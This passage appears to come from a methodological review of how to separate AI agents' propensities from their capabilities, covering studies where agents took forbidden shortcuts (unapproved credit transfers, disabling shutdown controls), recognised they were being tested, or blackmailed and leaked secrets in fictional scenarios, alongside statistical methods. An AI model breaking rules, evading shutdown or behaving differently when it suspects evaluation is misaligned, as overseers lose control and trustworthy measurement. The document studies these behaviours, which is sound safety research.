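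Each task has eight variants. The researchers ran each of ten models three times on all 56 combinations of task and variant, for a total of 1,680 runs. The table shows how many of the 210 runs of each variant included the shortcut. The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts follow from the differences it reports.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
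| Baseline: the rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
| The agent's actions are under observation | 6 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| The rules forbid the shortcut and the official route is blocked | 37 |

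The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models together, although the size of this gap is uncertain with only seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The 86 runs include 18 from the two variants that permitted the shortcut, so 5.1% is not quite a rate of rule-breaking. Without those variants, the rate is 5.4%.

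Where the official route was open, the models completed 98.9% of tasks. This makes it less likely that the low-scoring models were simply unable to take a shortcut, since they could evidently navigate the system, read the documents and use the tools. An agent that barely participated, as Kimi K2.5 often did in the study by Prasad and colleagues, would not have completed so many tasks.

But a model that completes the official procedure may not be able to take the shortcut, which may need different skills. Transferring credits takes a single command, while disabling a shutdown control may mean finding and editing a system file. The researchers did not run a condition in which they told each model to take the shortcut, so we don't know how often each one would succeed. The two variants that permit the shortcut can't replace this condition. Even in the one where the shortcut was useful, the models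 took it in only 8% of runs, presumably because the official route also worked.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Ability also matters most here. The researchers acknowledge that the agent needs the skill to get around the block as well as the willingness. Agents completed only 12.0% of tasks in this variant. Some of those that stopped may have been obeying the rules, while others may have found no way around the block.

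The budget task gives better evidence of a difference in tendency. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both scaled down their services and asked for an extension, but were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 then transferred the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and explained that a transfer needed the finance department's approval. Since GPT-5.5 identified the option and gave a reason for not using it, inability is an unlikely explanation. However, the comparison uses only one run of each model, and the paper presents it as an illustration.

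A follow-up experiment with the two Gemini models comes closer to holding ability constant. The researchers repeated the blocked variant on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers added a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, the models took it in 4 of 18. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from seven of its nine runs to none, and Gemini 3 Flash from six to four. The reminder didn't make the shortcut any harder, so the fall is good evidence that the models' willingness had changed. Comparing each model with itself shows that a tendency depends on the instructions. We would still need to know that the other models could take the shortcut before attributing the gap between them and Gemini to tendency.

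### Recognition of tests

An agent that recognises it is being evaluated may behave better than it would in real use. If some agents recognise evaluations more often than others, this alone can create a difference between them. Suppose agents A and B both edit the tests in 15% of runs when they don't suspect an evaluation, and never when they do. If A suspects an evaluation in 60% of its runs and B in none, A will edit the tests in 6% of runs and B in 15%. A capability condition wouldn't reveal the problem, because A would still edit the tests when told to. Repeating the runs wouldn't reveal it either, because A would recognise the evaluation just as often.

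Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to make their tasks look like ordinary work and searched the transcripts for signs that agents recognised they were being tested. Words such as "simulation" and "evaluator" appeared in 103 of the 1,680 runs, but mostly referred to something in the task. The researchers found 11 clear cases of recognition, or 0.65% of all runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that breaking the rules would mean failing "an alignment test". The agent did not take the shortcut in ten of the 11 runs. Even if it would otherwise have done so in all ten, the overall rate of shortcut-taking would have risen only from 5.1% to 5.7%.

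The cases where a model wrote that it was being tested can't explain the gap between the Gemini models and the rest. The clear cases were mostly from Gemini 3.1 Pro in the blocked variant, so if they had any effect, they made the gap smaller. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and the search could not cover encrypted reasoning. Providers also differ in how much of their models' reasoning they reveal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which never took the shortcut, might have recognised the tests more often than their transcripts suggest.

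Telling an agent that someone is watching can't replace measuring whether it recognises a test, because an agent can know that its employer monitors it and still believe that the work is real. In *Instrumental Choices*, the variant with observation had six cases and the baseline had four, so observation had no clear effect. PropensityBench has a type of pressure called "evaluation awareness", but this also concerns monitoring. Its messages tell the agent that fewer people are checking its actions and that it is less likely to be caught. Sehwag and colleagues therefore use it to test whether an agent misbehaves when it expects to get away with it, not whether it thinks the situation is a test.

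A more direct check would be to vary how realistic the same scenarios look without changing the task. If A's rate rose towards B's as the scenarios became more realistic, we would have reason to think that A had been recognising the tests. If the gap stayed the same across a wide range of realism, recognition would be a less likely explanation, although A might have recognised even the most realistic version.

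## How much of the difference between models follows general capability?

Telling agent A to edit the tests shows only whether it can. To find out whether more capable models tend to cheat more, researchers first have to combine the scores from many ability tests into one measure of general capability.

### Combining ability tests into one score

The simplest capability composite is an average of standardised scores. For each test, researchers subtract the average score of all the models and divide by the standard deviation, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. They then average each model's standardised scores. Without standardising, the test with the most widely spread scores would dominate the composite.

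Principal component analysis also adds up standardised scores, but it calculates the weights from the data. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most between models, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. A test gets a large weight if it correlates with many others and a weight near zero if it is unrelated to the rest. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

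If b tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component weights them equally and accounts for this share of the total variance:

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 ability tests for 26 chat models. The average correlation between the tests was 0.675. For that average, the formula gives a first component that accounts for 70.2% of the variance, and the actual figure was 70.8%. A large first component is therefore mostly a result of the tests correlating, and it does not explain why they correlate.

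A composite is more reliable when it includes more tests. If we treat everything specific to one test as error, and the average correlation between tests is 0.675, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.81 for a composite of two tests and 0.96 for a composite of 12.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. Epoch compared the other components with those from random data of the same shape, to see which were larger than chance would produce. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

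Models score high on the second component if they do well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively badly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Although this component is weak, adjusting only for the first could be misleading. These Claude models were better at agent tasks than their general score suggests, so a behaviour that requires skill at such tasks could look like a tendency specific to Claude.

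Many models had no score on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This may make the components look cleaner than they are.

It is also unclear why one component is so large. Epoch AI points out that a single ability may lie behind every test, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. In the second case, a behaviour might follow the composite only because developers worked on it at the same time as the abilities the composite measures.

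### Testing whether safety scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues introduced the usual test of whether a safety benchmark follows capability. They scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then calculated its rank correlation with the first component of the ability tests. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
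|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly where stereotypes might mislead | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests phrased to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
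| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that don't follow capability.

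They treat correlations below 0.40 as low. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.68, so the data can't show whether a benchmark near the threshold is above or below it. They also count strong negative correlations as low, including MACHIAVELLI's −0.50, which is as strong a relationship as 0.50. The square of a rank correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that follows the other, so about 25% of the variation on MACHIAVELLI follows capability, as does 45% on sycophancy, where more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

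Whether a property appears to follow capability can depend on how researchers score it. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On MMLU, one measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model usually gets a better score even if its calibration is no better. A cheating rate that counts only completed cheats similarly combines a model's willingness to cheat with its skill at cheating.

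A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because some safety properties may improve with capability. A more capable model may, for instance, be better at working out which actions its instructions forbid. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties may improve this way, and conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that greater capability won't solve on its own. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, they say the ideal is to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. A higher score on a benchmark that correlates with capability may therefore reflect a safer model, but we can't credit it to safety work alone.

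A commenter on the post objected that more capable models are usually newer and have probably had more safety training, so the correlation may only describe how developers have worked in the past. Researchers could also lower it by including more models with special safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlation is not causal and depends on the chosen models and ability tests. He suggested that the method makes most sense within one class or family of models.

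Sehwag and colleagues found that propensity was largely unrelated to general capability, but they tested only 12 models. With so few models, even a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.57.

In a larger survey, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They analysed 48 of the benchmarks after removing those with little spread between models or unreliable formatting. Knowledge benchmarks correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as reasoning benchmarks correlated with one another, which supports using a single composite. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly or not at all. Some safety benchmarks, including those on ethics, correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

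Desai and colleagues also predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether a language model graded both and whether both claimed to measure the same concept. The shared grading method had a large effect, and the shared concept had none. Two behaviour scores may therefore agree because the same kind of judge produced them. The researchers did not remove general ability from their comparisons, but they proposed that future work do so by subtracting the first principal component.

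### Removing capability from a comparison

We can estimate how much of the gap between two models follows capability by fitting a line that relates cheating rate to capability across many models. Suppose B cheats 9 points more often than A and is one standard deviation more capable. If cheating rates have a standard deviation of 8 points across models and a correlation of 0.60 with capability, the line predicts a gap of 0.60 × 8 = 4.8 points. That is about half of the actual gap, and capability does not predict the other 4.2 points.

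Partial correlation does the same for two behaviours at once. It could tell us, for example, whether models that cheat more than their capability predicts also take more risks than it predicts. There are three steps:

1. Fit a line that predicts the first behaviour from capability, and subtract the prediction from each model's score.
2. Do the same for the second behaviour.
3. Correlate the two sets of remainders.

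If x and y are the behaviours and z is capability, the result is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the two behaviours correlate at 0.60 with each other, and each correlates at 0.70 with capability. If they were related only through capability, we would expect a correlation of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Dividing the excess of 0.11 by 1 − 0.49 gives an adjusted correlation of 0.22. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.61.

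This calculation treats the composite as a perfect measure of capability. Random error in the composite lowers its correlation with everything else, so we subtract too little. We correct for this by dividing each correlation with capability by the square root of the composite's reliability before using the formula. The table shows how much this changes the example.

| Reliability of the composite | Corrected correlation with capability | Adjusted correlation between the behaviours |
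|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | −0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | Impossible (−1.18) |

With a reliability of 0.70, a modest positive relationship becomes negative. The values in the last row are impossible because two behaviours that both correlate at 0.90 with capability must correlate with each other at more than 0.60. If researchers get such a result, either the reliability they assumed is too low or the correlations contain a lot of sampling error. Error in the behaviour scores changes the size of the corrected value but not its sign.

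An imperfect composite can also leave a correlation between two behaviours after adjustment, even when capability fully explains their relationship. Suppose two behaviours each correlate at 0.80 with true capability and have nothing else in common, so they correlate with each other at 0.64. If the composite has a reliability of 0.70, it will correlate with each behaviour at only 0.67, and the adjusted correlation will be 0.35 instead of zero. Testing more models doesn't correct this error. A correlation of 0.35 is not significantly different from zero with 20 models but clearly is with 100, so we would be more confident in a false conclusion. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found the same pattern in simulations of psychology research. False positives were most common with large samples and moderate reliability,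 and in some cases their rate approached 100%.

Researchers rarely know the reliability exactly. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error for corrected correlations that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities. In our example, if the reliability could be anywhere between 0.70 and 0.90, the adjusted correlation could be positive or negative, so it is better to report results for a range of reliabilities than for one.

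Here, the composite's reliability means how well it measures the kind of capability that affects the behaviour. A long exam can give nearly the same result every time and still be a poor measure of how well a model uses tools.

### Four agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to agents, running four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released by nine developers in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models have AgentDojo results, so most of the analysis concerns the other three benchmarks, which have 18 models in common.

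Their composite is the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To calculate adjusted correlations, they converted all the scores to ranks and then followed the three steps above.

Whether R-Judge scores follow general capability depends on the metric. The official metric, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that a model catches) with precision (the share of its warnings that are correct). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity (the share of safe records that the model recognises as safe).

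| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

All four rows come from the same answers. A further weakness of F1 is that a model can score well without reading the records. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored below 0.69, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

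Correlations from the first few models were misleading. Across seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising safe behaviour were more willing to do harm. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what we would expect by chance from two unrelated benchmarks. The correlation between specificity and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20.

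They then compared capability and the safety scores with three outside measures. The first was success on 40 retail customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. The second was how often a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios that gave it a reason to do either. The third was resistance to three standard jailbreaks, using harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test. Each comparison covers 19 to 21 models.

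| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent safety, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm safety, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

More capable models completed more customer-service tasks but did not behave better in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Across the 20 models with both results, capability's correlation with task success was 1.00 higher than its correlation with good behaviour (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48). The evidence that more capable models behave worse is much weaker, because the correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44, with an interval from −0.85 to 0.09. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, that correlation was −0.16 across all 40 models and 0.07 across the 19 new ones. They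 can't tell whether the correlation differs between newer and older models, since the interval for the change includes zero. Capability accounted for about 19% of the variation in good behaviour among the original models and 3% among all 40.

The only adjusted correlation clearly different from zero is the 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Error in the capability composite is unlikely to have created this correlation, because such error leaves a spurious correlation only when both behaviours follow capability, and resistance to jailbreaks hardly did in these models. When the researchers resampled whole developers instead of individual models, its interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

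This is good evidence that willingness to help with harmful requests is partly a stable tendency that appears in two different tests. However, the tests measure nearly the same thing, and OpenAI models graded both. Desai and colleagues' finding about shared grading is a reason for caution, although the correlation was still 0.67 when a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model replaced the AgentHarm score. Two models also had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored as very safe, the correlation would have fallen to 0.46 and its interval would have included zero.

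The other adjusted correlations don't show that those safety scores are unrelated to the outside measures, because a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least 0.62.

Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark. They checked consistency by splitting each benchmark's items into halves. The corrected reliability was at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but 0.70 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Random sampling of words would have lowered reliability, so sampling probably had little effect on the rankings for the first three. But a change that affects a whole session, such as an update by the provider, would affect both halves alike, so only repeated sessions could detect it.

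The capability composite also covers only knowledge and reasoning in written exams. AgentHarm counts a failed harmful attempt as safe, so skill with tools can lower a model's safety score without affecting the composite. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety of the 18 models and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused most of the harmful tasks, or it may have tried them and failed.

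### Differences between developers

If models from different developers behave differently at the same level of capability, capability can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found large differences between such models. In their larger set, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively.

The relationship between capability and safety also differed from one developer to another.

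| Developer | Models | Correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks | Correlation of capability with resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

These correlations are very imprecise. With four models, even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, will occur by chance one time in 12. The averages across developers, weighted by the number of models, are −0.14 and 0.26. Calculating the correlation within families, as *Safetywashing* suggested, therefore doesn't yet give a consistent answer.

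The researchers also removed the effect of capability from the safety rankings of 33 models from seven developers. Differences between developers then accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers left out one developer at a time, these shares ranged from 27% to 39% and from 41% to 69%, respectively.

Differences in safety training are a plausible explanation, but the data can't confirm it. Developers also build models with different strengths, like those in the second component that Epoch AI found, and a composite of two exams would leave these in the remainder. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so the 33 models provide less evidence than 33 independent ones would.

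Instead of fitting a line, researchers can match models on capability, comparing only those with similar composite scores. They then don't have to assume that the behaviour rises or falls steadily with capability, but they must discard models without a close match. The composite should include the skills the behaviour depends on, because two models with equal exam scores may differ greatly at using tools.

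Matching models on their composite scores doesn't remove the error in those scores either. Suppose one developer's models average 1 on the composite, another's average −1, and we compare a model from each that scored 0. If the composite has a reliability of 0.70 within each developer's models, our best estimate of a model's true capability is 70% of its own score plus 30% of its developer's average. That gives 0.3 for the first model and −0.3 for the second, so the two models probably still differ in capability despite having the same score.

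### Testing whether the remainder repeats

A gap between models can disappear in fresh runs, and it can disappear when we adjust for capability. We can check for both at once by asking whether the part that doesn't follow capability repeats. The procedure combines split-half reliability with partial correlation:

1. Divide each model's runs at random into two halves, and calculate its behaviour rate in each.
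2. In each half, fit a line across models that predicts the rate from capability, and subtract the predictions.
3. Correlate the remainders from the two halves across models.

If the remainders are only chance, they will not agree. As before, V is the variance of the models' true rates and E the error variance of a half's rate, so the unadjusted halves correlate at V/(V + E). If a share c² of V follows capability, removing capability reduces V to V(1 − c²) but leaves the error unchanged, so the remainders correlate at

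V(1 − c²) / (V(1 − c²) + E)

The next table shows the result when V is four times E. The last column applies the Spearman–Brown correction.

| Share of true variation that follows capability | Correlation between the halves' remainders | Reliability with all runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

A behaviour score can be reliable even if the part that capability doesn't explain is unreliable. If capability explains most of the variation, researchers need many more runs to measure the rest. They also need enough models, because with only 20, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.86.

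We can apply a version of this test to AgentHarm. The two halves of its harmful tasks correlated at 0.93 across models. From the scores that Wang and colleagues report for 18 models, we calculate a rank correlation of about 0.12 between AgentHarm safety and GPQA. Because this correlation is so weak, the two halves would still correlate at about 0.93 after adjusting for GPQA. Most of the difference in AgentHarm scores is therefore repeatable across tasks and doesn't follow GPQA. Part of it may still come from skill with tools, as the result for Llama 3.1 8B suggests.

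Agreement between the halves shows that something repeatable is left, but it could still be capability. Suppose all the true variation follows capability and the composite has a reliability of 0.70. Removing capability completely would leave only chance, but the remainders in the example above would correlate at 0.55 because both contain the same part of capability that the composite failed to measure.

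Using separate ability tests for each half reduces this false agreement. If each half has its own composite with a reliability of 0.70 and independent errors, the correlation between the remainders falls from 0.55 to 0.16. It falls less if both composites leave out the same skill, so each composite should include some tests that require the agent to use tools over several steps.

If both halves contain runs of the same 20 programming jobs, agreement between them shows only that the remainder repeats on those jobs. Putting different jobs in each half also tests whether the remainder carries over to similar jobs.

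### When capability causes the tendency

Subtracting the difference predicted from capability can also remove part of a real difference in propensity. Suppose further training made B more capable, and its new skill at finding shortcuts made it more inclined to use them. The 4.8 points predicted from capability in our example would then be a real effect of B's training on how readily it cheats. If the more capable models were also newer, and changes in safety training had made them cheat more, the line would still predict 4.8 points even though capability had caused none of the increase.

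Adjustment can't distinguish these cases using correlations alone. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* illustrates this with an example from medicine. Suppose researchers test whether people who eat more have higher blood pressure, adjusting for salt intake. Salt might influence both how much people eat and their blood pressure, or eating more might raise blood pressure by increasing salt intake. The correlations and the statistical test are the same in both cases, but the adjustment removes part of the effect of eating more only in the second.

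Experiments can separate the effects of capability from those of safety training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came close to changing capability alone by varying how long a trained model reasons. Researchers could instead give copies of one model different safety training, check that their scores on ability tests stayed the same, and compare how often they cheat. A difference between the copies could not be due to general capability, and if the researchers trained several copies from different seeds, they could also distinguish it from chance variation in training.

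## Can one statistical model estimate capability and propensity together?

Researchers usually average runs, pair scenarios and subtract the part of a behavioural difference that varies with capability in separate steps. A regression on the individual runs can do all three at once. In principle, it can also estimate an agent's ability to perform a behaviour together with its tendency to do so, but only if the study has enough models and includes both runs in which researchers told the agent to perform the behaviour and runs in which they didn't.

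### A regression for individual runs

The behaviour either occurs in a run or doesn't, so the regression has to predict a probability. Logistic regression works with the odds, which are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rate of 20% means odds of 0.25, and a rate of 50% means odds of 1. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so we can build it up by adding terms:

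log odds = baseline + capability + model + scenario + model-by-scenario + condition

- The baseline applies to an average model in an average scenario when it is free to choose.
- The capability term is the model's score on a capability composite, multiplied by a slope that the regression estimates.
- The model term is how much more readily this model shows the behaviour than its capability predicts.
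- The scenario term is how much this scenario encourages the behaviour in every model.
- The model-by-scenario term covers cases where one model reacts to one scenario more strongly than the other terms predict.
- The condition term is the change when researchers tell the agent to perform the behaviour.

This is a mixed model because the slope and the condition are fixed effects, while the AI model, scenario and model-by-scenario terms are random effects. The main result for each random effect is its variance, which for the AI model term measures how much AI models differ from one another.

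Using one condition term for all agents is often too simple. In the earlier example, A edited the tests in 6% of runs when free to choose and 30% when told to, while B did so in 15% and 90%. The instruction multiplied A's odds by about 7 and B's by 51, so each agent needs its own condition term. These terms still don't measure how often each agent tries. To estimate that, we would multiply two logistic curves, one for whether the agent tries and one for whether an attempt succeeds, and fit the product to both conditions at once. We would again have to assume that the agents try when told to.

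The model-by-scenario term is often needed to fit the data, though it is easy to leave out. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that models can differ systematically in which questions favour them, apart from their overall performance. Roth and colleagues found the same pattern for cheating in their text games. Estimating this term takes repeated runs, because a surprising result from a single run of one model on one scenario could also be due to chance.

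### The share that follows capability

Suppose we first fit the regression without the capability term, and the variance between AI models is 1.0. When we add capability, the variance falls to 0.4, so 60% of it is associated with capability. In the first fit, a model one standard deviation above average has 2.7 times the average model's odds of showing the behaviour. In the second, a model one standard deviation above average for its capability has 1.9 times the odds of a typical model with the same capability. The other terms have to be the same in both fits, because adding a term that explains differences between runs changes the scale of all the rest.

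If we tested only ten models, the 60% estimate is very imprecise, however many times we ran each one. This share is the square of a correlation across models, here 0.77, and each model contributes one point to that correlation. More runs measure each point more precisely but don't add points. The table gives approximate intervals for a measured share of 60%, assuming unlimited runs.

| Models tested | 95% interval for the share |
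|---|---|
| 10 | 8% to 89% |
| 20 | 26% to 82% |
| 40 | 37% to 77% |
| 100 | 47% to 71% |

A mixed model can show which part of a study is too small. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted one to 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks of ability. Their regression has terms for models, tasks, harnesses and the interactions between them. Rankings of complete agents, each a model in a particular harness, had a reliability of at least 0.94 on every benchmark. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84, because a model that does well in one harness may do less well in another. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. A study of cheating that used one harness per model could not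 have found this problem.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Its basic curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73% for a question with a discrimination of 1 and 88% for one with a discrimination of 2. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, plain accuracy counts every question equally, whereas here the effect of a correct answer on the ability estimate depends on the question. If all questions have the same discrimination, the curve is a logistic mixed model with only a model term and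 a question term.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They counted the response each benchmark rewards, such as a refusal, as a correct answer. The estimated "ability", θ, is therefore partly a tendency. A model with a high θ on a refusal test may be more willing to refuse, or it may be better at recognising harmful requests, and the fitted curve does not separate the two.

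They also found that a single safety score would be misleading, because one underlying factor explained 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and a factor for harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (correlations of 0.67 to 0.77).

Even 192 models are few by the standards of educational testing. The researchers split the models in half and used one half to choose the 25 most discriminating questions. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be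 much less precise than those from large human samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also collected only one response per model and question, so their data can't separate lasting differences on a question from chance.

### Too little or too much of a propensity

In the basic curve, more ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that propensities are different, because too much or too little of one can lead to a wrong answer. One of their questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The correct choice is the 50% chance of $30, which has the highest average payoff. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both get it wrong.

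They therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two curves:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), θ is now the model's propensity, and r is half the distance between the limits. The first curve lowers the probability of success when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when the model has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the interval. The slope a′ is a + exp(1/r) − 1, which makes the curves steeper for narrow intervals and keeps the probability near 50% at the limits. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the basic ability curve.

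For the question about money, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale where higher means more cautious. With a = 1, a model at −1 always succeeds. The probability of success falls to 90% for a model at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2.

GPT-4.1 set the limits by reading each question and applying a written scale from −3 to +3. The researchers then estimated each model's propensity by maximum likelihood, choosing the θ that makes its actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Because the limits don't come from other models' answers, one model is enough for a fit, but the estimates depend on GPT-4.1's judgement. The annotation prompt also defines a limit as the last whole level at which a model would succeed more than half the time, while the curve treats it as the point where success is about 50%, so the intervals are probably a little too narrow and the estimates may be slightly biased.

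The researchers wrote about 350 easy questions for each of four propensities:

- preferring red to blue
- avoiding risk
- seeking or avoiding social contact
- answering questions beyond one's knowledge, which they call ultracrepidarianism

The twelve models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered with and without the prompts described earlier, which asked for a level from −3 to +3.

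### Prompted levels and defaults

The prompts usually worked, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the requested and measured levels in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but in only 4 of the 12 for social contact. These correlations measure how well a model follows instructions about a propensity. The prompt for +2 on risk, for example, is an instruction to override the average payoff unless the risky option has a massive advantage.

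Claims that two agents differ are usually about their defaults, which were harder to measure. Some defaults were far from neutral. Llama 3.2, for example, strongly preferred risk, at −2.79. But for risk, the fitted curve poorly predicted which questions a model would get right without special instructions. On a scale where 0 means no better than a constant prediction and 1 means perfect, the fit was 0.12 or lower for 11 of the 12 models. Some of these models may have rarely made mistakes, which left few errors to predict. GPT-4o and o1 both had a default of −1.34 with a fit slightly below zero, so we would not rely on those two values.

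### Predicting results on other tests

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried to predict which of 360 questions a model would answer correctly, to find out whether propensities matter once capability is known. Half the questions could be answered from the accompanying text, and for the other half the correct response was to say that the text gave no answer. GPT-4.1 rated each question on 18 capabilities it might require, such as logical reasoning, and on the four propensities. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on nine-tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest.

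They measure the forest's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the forest ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They report that adding propensities usually raised AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03, with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the exception.

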